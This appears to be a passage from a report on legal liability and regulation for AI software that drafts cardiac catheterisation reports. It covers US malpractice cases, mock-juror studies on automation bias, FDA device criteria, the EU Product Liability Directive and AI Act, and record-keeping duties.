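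The breach would also be harder to prove if the software had made a wrong measurement instead. An operator who left a narrowing untreated because software estimated its fractional flow reserve (FFR) at 0.86, when the true value was 0.76, could not have seen the mistake on the film. If the outline of the artery looked right and her colleagues used the same product in the same way, she probably met the standard of care.

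### Following or rejecting the software's advice

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out how American malpractice law would treat doctors who follow or reject AI advice. Liability depends on whether the advice matches standard care, whether it is right for the patient and whether the doctor follows it, which gives eight combinations. In four of them the patient gets the right treatment, so there is no harm to sue over. The table shows the other four, with examples from the cath lab.

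| Advice | Doctor | Example | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and right | Rejects it | Software advises a surgical opinion on a 60% left main stenosis, and the operator ignores it. | Probably |
| Standard but wrong | Follows it | Software advises a stent for an FFR of 0.76, but this patient would have done better without one. | Probably not |
| Non-standard but right | Rejects it | Software advises a stent for an FFR of 0.84. The operator declines, and the narrowing later causes a heart attack. | Probably not |
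| Non-standard and wrong | Follows it | Software advises against a surgical opinion on a 60% left main stenosis, and the operator agrees. | Probably |

In every row of the table, the doctor avoids liability if she does what careful colleagues would do without the software. Radiology Business notes in its account of the article that doctors are therefore safest using AI only to confirm current practice, which gives up much of its possible benefit. Price and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec, expected courts to accept AI advice as a defence for departing from standard care well before holding doctors liable for rejecting it.

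Ordinary people may already be more lenient than the table suggests. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected AI advice. The researchers concluded that following non-standard AI advice is probably less risky for doctors than many think.

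These scenarios fit decision aids better than draft reports, because a draft states findings rather than recommending a treatment. No cardiologist would call it standard care to report a visible left main stenosis as normal, so signing the man's draft is closest to the scenario in the last row.

### What American courts have decided about software

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 American court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases concerned faults in software that manages care, clinicians who relied on software for a decision, or software inside devices such as drug pumps. Courts did not seem to distinguish AI from older software, so these cases could influence how judges treat language models.

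*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Alabama Supreme Court, 2023), a case about heart screening, resembles the left main case in some ways. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic because his father had died of an inherited heart defect. Clinic staff took measurements from an ultrasound of Sampson's heart and sent them to HeartWise, a Texas company whose software classed them as "normal". A doctor at the clinic reviewed the resulting report, and a nurse practitioner told Sampson that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart muscle disease. The doctor later testified that he did not believe HeartWise had received the ultrasound images, and that nobody had interpreted the film before Sampson died.

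The court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its two doctors because they had not asked the trial judge to dismiss those claims. This was a procedural ruling, and the court did not decide whether the doctors should have looked at the film or sent it to somebody who could interpret it. Mello and Guha's summary links the revival to the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's result, which makes the ruling sound more helpful to patients than it was.

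The negligence claim against HeartWise failed. The family's own expert blamed the clinic for using the program on a 29-year-old when it was designed for people in their fifties. According to Mello and Guha, it also mattered that the licence left final decisions to the doctors. A fraud claim survived because the family had read HeartWise's promises about the program before the tests. Such a claim would rarely help a cath lab patient, who is unlikely to have seen an advertisement for drafting software.

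A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, though many American cardiologists are not hospital employees. It can also be negligent itself, for example by failing to maintain its software. Mello and Guha cite a case in which patients accused an Atlanta hospital of harming them by not updating a surgical microscope. In the left main case, the daughter's lawyer would ask whether anyone had tested the drafting program on abnormal arteries, whether operators had complained about it, and how much time they had to review a draft.

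Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals judge a tool's legal risk by how likely it is to make errors, how likely people are to catch them, how much harm an uncaught error could do and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. A drafted left main finding is risky on at least two of these counts, because an error would be easy to miss and could do serious harm. A wrong volume of contrast dye is also easy to miss, but it would usually do much less harm.

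None of these cases involved a report drafted by a language model. Lawsuits about new medical technology can take years to appear. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures that the radiologist Leonard Berlin collected in Cook County, Illinois, where the first suit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT after eight years and the first over MRI after four.

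### Can the software maker be liable for a bad sign-off screen?

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's ruling in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022) shows how a patient might sue a software company over something a doctor signed. In setting out the facts, the court took the evidence in the light most favourable to the patient.

In April 2016 the surgeon Alexandria Booth removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, aged 25, at a hospital in Virginia. Taylor had sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing during sleep, so Booth wanted a monitor to measure his blood oxygen continuously and sound an alarm if it fell. She entered the order at 4:34 p.m. in software made by Cerner and selected "once" from a menu. Without her knowledge, that selection set the monitoring to start at 10 a.m. the next day, a default the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed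 4:34 p.m., and the hospital could not change that display.

A second screen showed the correct start time, but the order was the last of 30, and the screen displayed details for only the first few. Booth could have scrolled through the rest, but the software let her sign all 30 together without scrolling, and she did. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen overnight. At about 10:30 the next morning Booth found him unresponsive, and he was left with brain damage.

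Taylor's grandmother settled with the hospital and Booth's employer, then sued Cerner for $50 million. The judge ruled for Cerner without a trial. The appeal court overturned that decision by two votes to one, holding that a jury could find that the misleading start time and the option to approve orders unseen were design defects. The grandmother's experts based their criticism on published standards for usable software. One of these standards, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats inadequate feedback about what the automation has done as a cause of user error. A jury could also find that Cerner should have warned users, because a doctor elsewhere had complained in 2009 that the software had moved a patient's medication to the next day.

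Cerner argued that Booth, the nurses and the hospital were obvious alternative causes of the injury. But under Virginia law an injury can have several causes, and each negligent party is liable for it. The grandmother therefore did not have to rule out other people's mistakes. To avoid liability on that ground, Cerner would have to prove that its own negligence had not contributed "in the slightest degree". By this reasoning, an operator's signature would not automatically protect the company that drafted her report.

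The ruling is not binding precedent, and it decided only that the claims should go to trial, not that Cerner was liable. American law is also unsettled on whether software is a product. According to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), most decisions suggest that computerised information is not a product, though *Lowe* leaves the question open. For some medical devices, federal approval blocks claims in state courts.

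A drafting program could have similar defects. It might write "left main normal" when nobody has mentioned the left main, without warning the operator that the sentence is a guess. It might also let her sign from a screen that shows only the impression, so that she can approve the rest of the report without seeing it.

The daughter would probably do better to challenge these features than the language model itself. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggle unless they can identify a specific design defect and show how and why the error occurred. Few experts could explain why a language model wrote "normal" in a particular report, but any competent one could explain why a program should flag a finding that has no source.

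### Contracts that move the cost to hospitals

The contract between the hospital and the software company often decides who pays. Mello and Guha recommend indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover some of the other's losses. For example, the company could pay for errors in the model's output, and the hospital could pay for errors caused by poor installation or misuse. They also recommend minimum insurance requirements and a duty for the company to share information about how it tested the model. In 2024, they thought hospitals could bargain for such terms because many developers were competing for their business.

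This division works poorly for draft reports. A mistaken "Left main normal" is plainly an output error, but if the licence requires a clinician to verify every draft, the company can call the operator's failure to correct it misuse. Draft errors seldom reach a patient unless the clinician has missed them, so a strict verification clause could make the hospital pay for nearly every harmful mistake.

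A hospital could instead ask the company to cover errors that remain after an ordinary review, and define "ordinary" by testing its own operators. It could also require the company to keep the original draft, the sources for each sentence and a record of every edit. Without these, neither side could show whether a false finding came from the software or a person. The hospital should also check the company's finances, because a start-up with $5 million of insurance can't pay a $50 million claim it has promised to cover.

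### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

Juries often hear American malpractice cases that go to trial. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how more than 1,300 people would judge a radiologist's error. Participants read about two invented lawsuits. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly varied what participants were told about AI.

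| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and its rate of such errors was given | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it more harshly when the software had been right. Bernstein attributes this to people assuming that AI gets everything right until they learn its error rate. That fits his finding that learning error rates generally made participants more sympathetic to the radiologist. When both the radiologist and the software had missed the bleed, participants may also have reasoned that software with a low error rate would miss only a bleed that was hard to see.

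Jurors would probably be less forgiving of the operator in the left main case than of the radiologist in the experiment, even though the software was wrong too. The radiologist had overlooked the bleed, whereas the operator had seen the stenosis and then signed a report that contradicted what she had seen. Her position would be even worse if a second program had correctly measured the stenosis at 60% and that result was still on the hospital's server.

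A follow-up experiment tested whether the way a radiologist reviews a scan affects the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 282 people read about the same brain bleed, this time always with an AI system that had correctly flagged the scan. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the flag, or twice, first without AI and then with the flag. Among participants told of a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told of two. The margin of error on this 22-point difference is about 11 points either way.

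The double reading brought the figure close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI, though the 56% comes from the earlier experiment. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the counts give about 41%.

Recording an unaided reading first may therefore protect doctors in court more than it protects patients. In the Milan mammography study, doing so made no clear difference to how often wrong AI ratings misled radiologists. A hospital that adopted this practice on legal advice could face fewer successful lawsuits and still miss as many findings.

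In these experiments, unlike in a real trial, each participant read a short summary and decided alone, without hearing expert witnesses. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether a double reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality, as the AI did in the left main case. Most malpractice claims also settle out of court, so lawyers' guesses about what a jury would decide may matter more than actual verdicts.

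### The European Union's new product liability rules

Suppose instead that the man was treated in Munich in 2027, and that the drafting software had come onto the market that January. Under German law, his daughter's claims against the operator and the hospital would still generally require fault. Other EU countries have similar rules. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* (2025), for instance, lists fault, harm and a clear causal link as the requirements for holding a radiologist liable in Romania.

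An AI Liability Directive would have made such fault-based claims easier to prove when AI was involved. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026) in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. Claims against doctors and hospitals therefore still depend mostly on national law.

The daughter's claim against the software company would be much easier in the European Union than in the United States. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product. She would have to prove that the software was defective, that her father suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless.

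A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider both its foreseeable use and its instructions. The daughter could argue that any company selling to busy cath labs should foresee that operators will sometimes sign drafts without reading them closely. The company could reply that its instructions told operators to check every line. It might also argue that the report is only information. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), information such as an e-book is not a product under the directive. That argument looks weak, because the daughter's complaint would be about the program that wrote the report.

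The directive also helps claimants obtain evidence. Once the daughter had presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court could order the company to disclose relevant documents, such as its test results for left main stenoses or complaints from other hospitals. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company refused to comply, the court would presume that the software was defective.

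Courts must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, they presume that the defect caused the damage. They also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

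These rules could change the result on causation. A fatal heart attack is a typical consequence of an untreated left main stenosis, so once the daughter had proved a defect, the court would probably presume that the defect caused the death. The company would then have to rebut that presumption, perhaps with evidence that there was only a 40% chance that the error caused the death.

The operator's mistake would not reduce what the company owed the family, because the directive bars any reduction for a third party's act or omission. The company also could not rely on a licence that made the hospital responsible for all errors, because no contract can limit its liability towards the injured person. The company might still recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards, under German law or the contract.

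Hospitals that build their own drafting tools may face the same liability, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that built such software into a product it sells could still be liable for the software's faults.

### When and where the directive applies

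The directive covers products that first go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, a date that a May 2026 correction moved one day earlier. Software already on the market by then stays under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new ones. For software that changes every few weeks, lawyers may have to argue over which version produced the report. The company cannot escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect if it controlled that update.

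Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by the same date, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and 12 countries had drafts. Seven had taken only first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, including software suppliers that nobody has sued. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the Irish government had not published a draft by 4 December, although it had said it would meet the deadline.

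The delays matter because a patient cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company until it is written into national law. The national versions will also differ slightly. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose milder wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for patients there to rely on the presumption about complex products.

The United Kingdom is considering a similar change. Its Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products, and expects to report in late 2027.

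### Is it fair to blame the person who signs?

One argument for holding the operator responsible is that, unlike the software company, she was in the room, saw the stenosis and could have corrected the draft in seconds. If her signature carried no responsibility, the family doctor and the surgeon could not rely on the report without checking the angiogram themselves. Hospitals might also buy worse software if someone else always paid for its mistakes.

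Judge Wilkinson, dissenting in *Lowe*, called the case a classic example of negligence by the people caring for the patient. He noted that staff had used Cerner's software for six years without mishap, that the second screen showed the correct time, and that nurses had missed other chances to protect Taylor. He also feared that making software companies pay for users' mistakes would discourage products that make care safer.

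The opposing argument is that these mistakes are predictable. Each error planted in drafted messages got past most of the physicians who reviewed them. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a study of chest X-rays, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormal cases without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when AI wrongly reported nothing abnormal. If a company knows this and still sells a product that depends on perfect review, it has chosen a weak safeguard. The operator usually doesn't choose the software or decide how much time she has for each report.

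This evidence also creates a problem for malpractice law. Mello and Guha explain that courts generally judge a doctor by what other specialists would have done. If most careful cardiologists would have missed an error, it is hard to call missing it a breach. A court could still find a breach by holding that the standard is what careful doctors ought to do, however common the lapse. Jurors also judge with hindsight. Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once somebody points out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors find it hard to excuse the radiologist who missed it. A report that wrongly said "left main normal" would look just as glaring in court.

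The risk of blame can also change how doctors treat patients. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, argues in Penn State's account that doctors have strong reasons not to contradict AI, because it will count against them if they disagree and are wrong. Patients then have unnecessary tests.

A test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 helps to separate two kinds of mistake. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

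B < P × L

Suppose one draft in 2,000 wrongly describes a diseased left main artery as normal, one such error in ten causes a death, and a court values each death at $1 million. The expected loss is then $50 per report. Looking again at the left main line takes ten seconds, which costs about 80 cents of a cardiologist's time. Even if this catches only 30% of the errors, it prevents $15 of expected harm per report, so an operator who skips it is negligent by Hand's test.

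An operator who rereads the report but still misses the error has taken the precaution, so the test gives no reason to blame her for the result. The company could be blamed under the same test for leaving out a compulsory left main field. If that field also took ten seconds but caught 90% of errors, it would prevent $45 of harm per report, three times as much as rereading. These figures are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a wide margin to justify leaving out the field.

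It is fair to blame an operator who signs without reading, and much less fair to blame one who reads carefully and misses an error that most of her colleagues would also miss. The signature looks the same in both cases, but the software's log could help to tell them apart, because it can record how long the draft was open and which parts the operator viewed. If the hospital or the company had kept the log, it would probably count against an operator who signed at once and in favour of one who read carefully.

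## What do device rules, AI laws and professional bodies require?

Regulators can examine software before a hospital buys it, while courts usually consider a faulty report after somebody has been hurt. In the United States, regulators examine only some of the programs that draft cath reports, depending mainly on each program's input.

Suppose three programs each draft a report that wrongly describes the 71-year-old man's narrowed left main artery as normal. The first generates sentences from a diagram of the arteries, the second rewrites the operator's dictation, and the third analyses the angiogram. The error is equally dangerous in all three drafts, but only the third program is clearly a medical device under American law.

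### Which drafting programs are devices in the United States?

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices, applies that exclusion. In the full text, FDA (2026) sets out four criteria from section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software has to meet all of them to escape the definition:

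1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation herself, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

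The guidance doesn't mention cath reports, so the table applies these criteria by analogy.

| How the program drafts | Input | First criterion | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, as in AutoSummary | Percentages and properties that staff enter | Met | Not a device |
| Language model | Dictation, forms and logged results | Usually met | Not a device, or one that the FDA leaves alone |
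| Image model, as in CARDEA or DeepCORO-CLIP | The angiogram | Failed | Device |

AutoSummary does not process the film, and the FDA lists patient data reports and summaries as examples of software that can be excluded from device law. A program that only restates someone's findings may not need that exclusion, because software is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment.

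The FDA's closest example for language models is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary for the report. The summary can include a specific diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the summary. The FDA normally treats a single specific recommendation as failing the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules.

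This policy gives manufacturers less certainty than the exclusion, because the FDA can change it without a change in the law. National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will decide whether only one option is appropriate. There is a good case that only one is appropriate when a draft recommends discussing a 60% left main stenosis with a surgeon. The case is weaker for a draft that recommends a stent for an FFR of 0.79, since many cardiologists would consider medicines a reasonable alternative.

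The software in the radiology example becomes a device if it also analyses the image to produce findings or measurements. CARDEA, CAG-VLM and DeepCORO-CLIP would therefore all be devices if companies sold them for clinical use in the United States, even though DeepCORO-CLIP fills in a template instead of composing prose. The FDA also lists software that estimates FFR from CT scans as a device, and programs that estimate it from angiograms do the same job with a different image. *Governing the Unbound* (Lata, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) includes CathWorks' FFR product in its list of cleared devices for interventional cardiology.

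A drafting program can copy an FFR of 0.86 from cleared software without becoming a regulated device itself, because the FDA generally counts a device's result as medical information if the hospital uses the device as its labelling requires. The FDA's review of the cleared software covers how it calculates the number, but not whether the drafting program puts the number beside the right artery. Morgado and colleagues found that language models often make that kind of mistake, even with finished reports.

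The procedure log is a less obvious problem. One blood pressure reading is medical information, but a series can be a "pattern", which fails the first criterion. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and gives hourly oxygen and heart rate measurements as an example of a pattern. A program that copies the opening aortic pressure into the draft should fall outside device law, but one that examines the pressure tracing and writes "stable throughout" would probably be a device, although both entries look like routine documentation.

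The test also depends on what the maker intends, so a dictation program does not become a device because it inserts "left main normal" when nobody dictated it. Exempting such a program from device rules makes sense if it changes only the wording, but is much harder to defend if it can also add findings. One argument for the exemption is that the operator supplied the findings and can correct the text, and that device rules would slow down software that mostly saves typing. But this argument relies on the operator reading the draft well, and in Biro and colleagues' experiment each planted error was left uncorrected by most of the physicians.

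### What the FDA says about automation bias

The FDA considers automation bias when interpreting the fourth criterion. Its guidance states that this bias increases in urgent situations, when users have too little time to consider other information.

For this reason, software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion and remains a device, even if it uses no images. One of the FDA's examples is software that combines reported ECG changes with blood tests to identify a possible heart attack. A company that sold a language model to advise operators when a patient's blood pressure collapses during PCI would presumably need to follow the device rules. A general chatbot is harder to classify, because its maker may not intend doctors to use it that way. Software that gives advice for after the procedure can fall outside device law if it lists follow-up options and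 shows the basis for them.

The FDA issued two versions of the guidance in January 2026. On 6 January, it removed most of the statements that software for urgent use automatically fails the third criterion, but left at least one in place, possibly an oversight, according to National Law Review. On 29 January, it deleted a reference to time-critical decisions as a minor correction. Software for urgent decisions is still a device, mainly because of the fourth criterion.

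Having time to check does not by itself prevent over-reliance, though the FDA is right that hurry makes checking harder. Flawed advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they faced no emergency. A program could meet the FDA's fourth criterion by clearly explaining the basis for its advice, even if doctors never read the explanation.

The agency recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, software show the user relevant unknowns, including missing or unexpected input. This would help more directly, because a drafting program that followed the advice would write "left main: no finding dictated" instead of "normal". Unfortunately, the recommendation is for developers who want advice-giving software to qualify for the exclusion. A program that only rewords dictation may fall outside device law without following it.

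### European device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but it has no equivalent of the American four-part exclusion. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, and it is class IIb or III if those decisions could cause serious or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in class IIa or above.

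Programs that estimate FFR or draft findings from the angiogram would need this assessment. A program that recommends surgery from a typed report might also need it, although the program could fall outside device law in the United States. Software that only tidies up dictation probably has no medical purpose of its own, but that would be harder to argue if its maker added severity grades or treatment advice.

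The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the vast majority of AI medical devices fall into this group because a notified body must assess them. Some class I devices, which manufacturers can certify themselves, may fall outside it.

The high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, which come under Annex I of the Act. The European Commission's *Timeline implementation EU AI Act* gives the same date for AI in regulated products. The rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III, such as certain biometric systems.

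The European Parliament wanted to regulate AI in medical devices through device law, as the amendment now does for machinery. Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise rejected this, so manufacturers will have to satisfy both sets of rules. To reduce duplication, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act. This power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission could limit Article 14, on human oversight, but not Article 26, on the duties of users. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework, so the rules could change again before 2028.

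Older products may be exempt for much longer. If a QFR program first goes on sale before 2 August 2028, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Until then, the maker can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some programs sold to public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

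The amendment could also lead to disputes about drafting features inside larger products. AI that a product uses only for convenience or automation is not a "safety component", but AI whose failure would endanger health is. A manufacturer might argue that automatic drafting is a convenience, but that argument would be weak for a program whose errors could leave the next doctor unaware of left main disease.

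Hospitals that draft reports with AI not covered by device law must still take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use it. This is their one general duty, and it has applied since February 2025. The July amendment made it milder, and hospitals do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy.

The AI Act also requires makers of software that generates text to mark its output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Software on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The rule exempts programs that only assist with editing or leave the meaning of the input largely unchanged, and a company selling a dictation tool would probably rely on that exemption. If a program marked its text, an auditor could tell which reports began as AI drafts, but not whether anyone checked them.

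### Human oversight and the duties of hospitals

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Manufacturers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output (European Commission, *Article 14*).

A manufacturer could try to satisfy the last requirement with a training video and a warning on the sign-off screen, but experiments with such warnings give little reason to think this would work. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, similarly argues that Article 14 puts the duty on manufacturers without adequately addressing design and working conditions as causes of the bias, and that courts would find it hard to enforce awareness.

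In the left main case, awareness means that the operator knows drafts can be wrong. A change in design would leave the left main field blank until she fills it in, and a change in working conditions would give her three minutes to read the report instead of 30 seconds. Article 14 does not mention either change. A regulator could perhaps demand the blank field under the general requirement for effective oversight, but only the hospital can give her more time.

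The European Commission's *Article 26* explains that users of high-risk systems, including hospitals, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and report risks and incidents. They must also manage the input data they control. A cath lab that knew its FFR program failed on films with too little dye would therefore have to do something about those films.

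Hospitals must also keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* requires them to do so for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The man with the left main stenosis died eight months after his angiogram. A hospital that deleted its logs at six months would not have had them when his daughter asked what had happened. It might also have broken the rule, because six months is hard to justify as an appropriate period for reports that doctors use for years.

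### Rules about signing the record

American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must follow federal rules on medical records whether or not their reporting software counts as a medical device. Under 42 CFR 482.24, every entry must be legible, complete, dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service. The hospital must also have a reliable way to identify who wrote each entry, and must keep records for at least five years.

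Under the government's instructions to hospital inspectors, a doctor cannot authenticate an entry that she is unable to review, for example because nobody has transcribed it yet. A hospital also cannot treat her failure to object within a set time as a signature, so a system that automatically finalised AI drafts after 24 hours would break the rule. But an operator who opens a two-page draft and signs it six seconds later has still dated, timed and authenticated it, and her signature shows that she is responsible for the report, not that she read it.

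Texas goes further with Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025. Health care practitioners may use AI for diagnostic purposes if they review all records created with it, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI this way. The law allows civil penalties from $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for some deliberate ones.

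The Texas duty clearly applies to a program that suggests findings from the film. It applies less clearly to dictation software, because the duty is a condition in a provision on diagnostic use, and a hospital could argue that rewording is not diagnosis. The law also does not define an adequate review. A hospital in Texas would be unwise to rely on either gap, since the operator should read the report anyway.

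The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. The policy holds doctors ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. It also expects them to be able to explain why they followed or rejected an AI recommendation, much as Sokol advises. The policy is not law, but state boards can use it when they judge complaints.

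This seems stricter than the negligence standard in malpractice cases, because the federation's language suggests that the physician is responsible for the harm even if careful colleagues would also have missed the error. In practice, a board would presumably still consider whether the physician acted reasonably. If Biro's physicians are typical, disciplining every doctor who overlooked a believable error would eventually punish most of the profession.

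### What cardiology societies ask for

Lata and colleagues wrote their article for the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography & Interventions (SCAI), the American society for cardiologists who perform catheter procedures. They want physicians to keep the final say in clinical decisions and AI systems to "show their work" so that physicians can evaluate recommendations. They also want the society to train its members, develop best practices and help write regulations.

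The article describes automated procedural documentation as an emerging use but does not say how operators should review it. It focuses mainly on protecting the physician's final say from software. The experiments on drafts suggest a different danger, that physicians will keep the final say but approve whatever the software wrote. A professional society that wants to preserve physicians' judgement would also have to consider how much time they have to use it.

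The American College of Cardiology's 2014 call for a separate procedure log is more practical, though it predates language models. A separate log is more valuable now, because one that staff keep independently can expose an error in an AI draft. If the same model writes both documents, both could include a balloon that was never used or omit a complication.

The European guidelines' recommendation of QFR concerns whether to use a software measurement, not how to check a drafted report.

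The rules for software that reads angiograms are reasonably clear in both the United States and Europe. The uncertainty mostly concerns software that turns words into reports. McAuliffe (2026), in *Part 3* of his series on AI in the cath lab, is therefore too sweeping when he calls the field "largely devoid of regulatory clarity", but his complaint that cardiologists are learning about these tools without useful guidance from professional societies seems fair.

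McAuliffe suggests that operators ask which patients' data a new tool was trained on, which use the FDA cleared it for, who paid for the validation, and whether the algorithm keeps changing after the sale. Perhaps the most useful question is how they would recognise a failure during a live case. For a drafting program, an operator could ask the seller to show what the program writes when nobody mentions the left main artery.

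### What a hospital should keep

If only the signed report survives, nobody can tell whether "left main normal" came from the dictation, the speech recognition, the language model or a later edit. An error from each source would need a different fix and could lead to a different result in court.

| Record | What it could show in the left main case | Do the rules above require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Film, log and pressure recordings | Whether the stenosis was visible and what staff recorded | Partly. Another federal rule requires US hospitals to keep X-ray images for five years |
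| Dictation recording and transcript | Whether the operator said "sixty" and what the software heard | Not by name |
| Software version and prompt | Which other reports might contain the same fault | Not by name, though logs of high-risk systems may include the version |
| Original draft | Whether the error came from software or a person | Not by name, though such logs may include it |
| Edits before sign-off | Who changed what | Not by name |
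| Signer, date and time | Who adopted the report and when | Yes, in US hospitals |
| Time open and sections viewed | Whether the operator could have read the line | No |

Other record laws fill some of the gaps. American health privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, but don't specify that they must save the text of an unsigned draft. Germany's Civil Code requires any correction to a patient's record to leave the original content and the date of the change visible, and doctors generally have to keep the record for ten years. The German rule would reveal a change made after sign-off, but it is less clear whether it covers an AI draft, which may not be part of the record until the operator signs it.

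A hospital that saves the software version still needs to save the draft, because a language model can produce different text from the same dictation, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version by the time anyone investigates. If one report contains an invented finding, knowing the version lets the hospital search for every other report that version drafted.

Storage costs are a weak reason to delete this material. In a lab with 2,000 procedures a year, 20 minutes of dictation per case at half a megabyte a minute comes to about 20 gigabytes, and the drafts and edits would add very little. Privacy is a stronger reason. A microphone in the cath lab also records frightened patients and staff talking about other things, and European data protection law does not allow hospitals to keep personal data longer than they need it. A hospital could reduce the problem by recording only while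 the operator is dictating and by deleting the audio sooner than the transcript and draft.

Some hospital lawyers may also prefer to delete drafts, because a patient's lawyer could use them to show that an operator signed an obvious error. But deleting drafts would remove evidence that protects careful operators and, in Europe, could make it harder to recover money from the manufacturer.

The hospital may not have these records. Article 26 requires it to keep automatic logs only to the extent that they are under its control, and many language models run on the supplier's servers. The contract should therefore require the supplier to send the records to the hospital when the operator signs the report, not just to keep them. If the hospital asks for them only after a patient dies, the supplier may already have deleted them.
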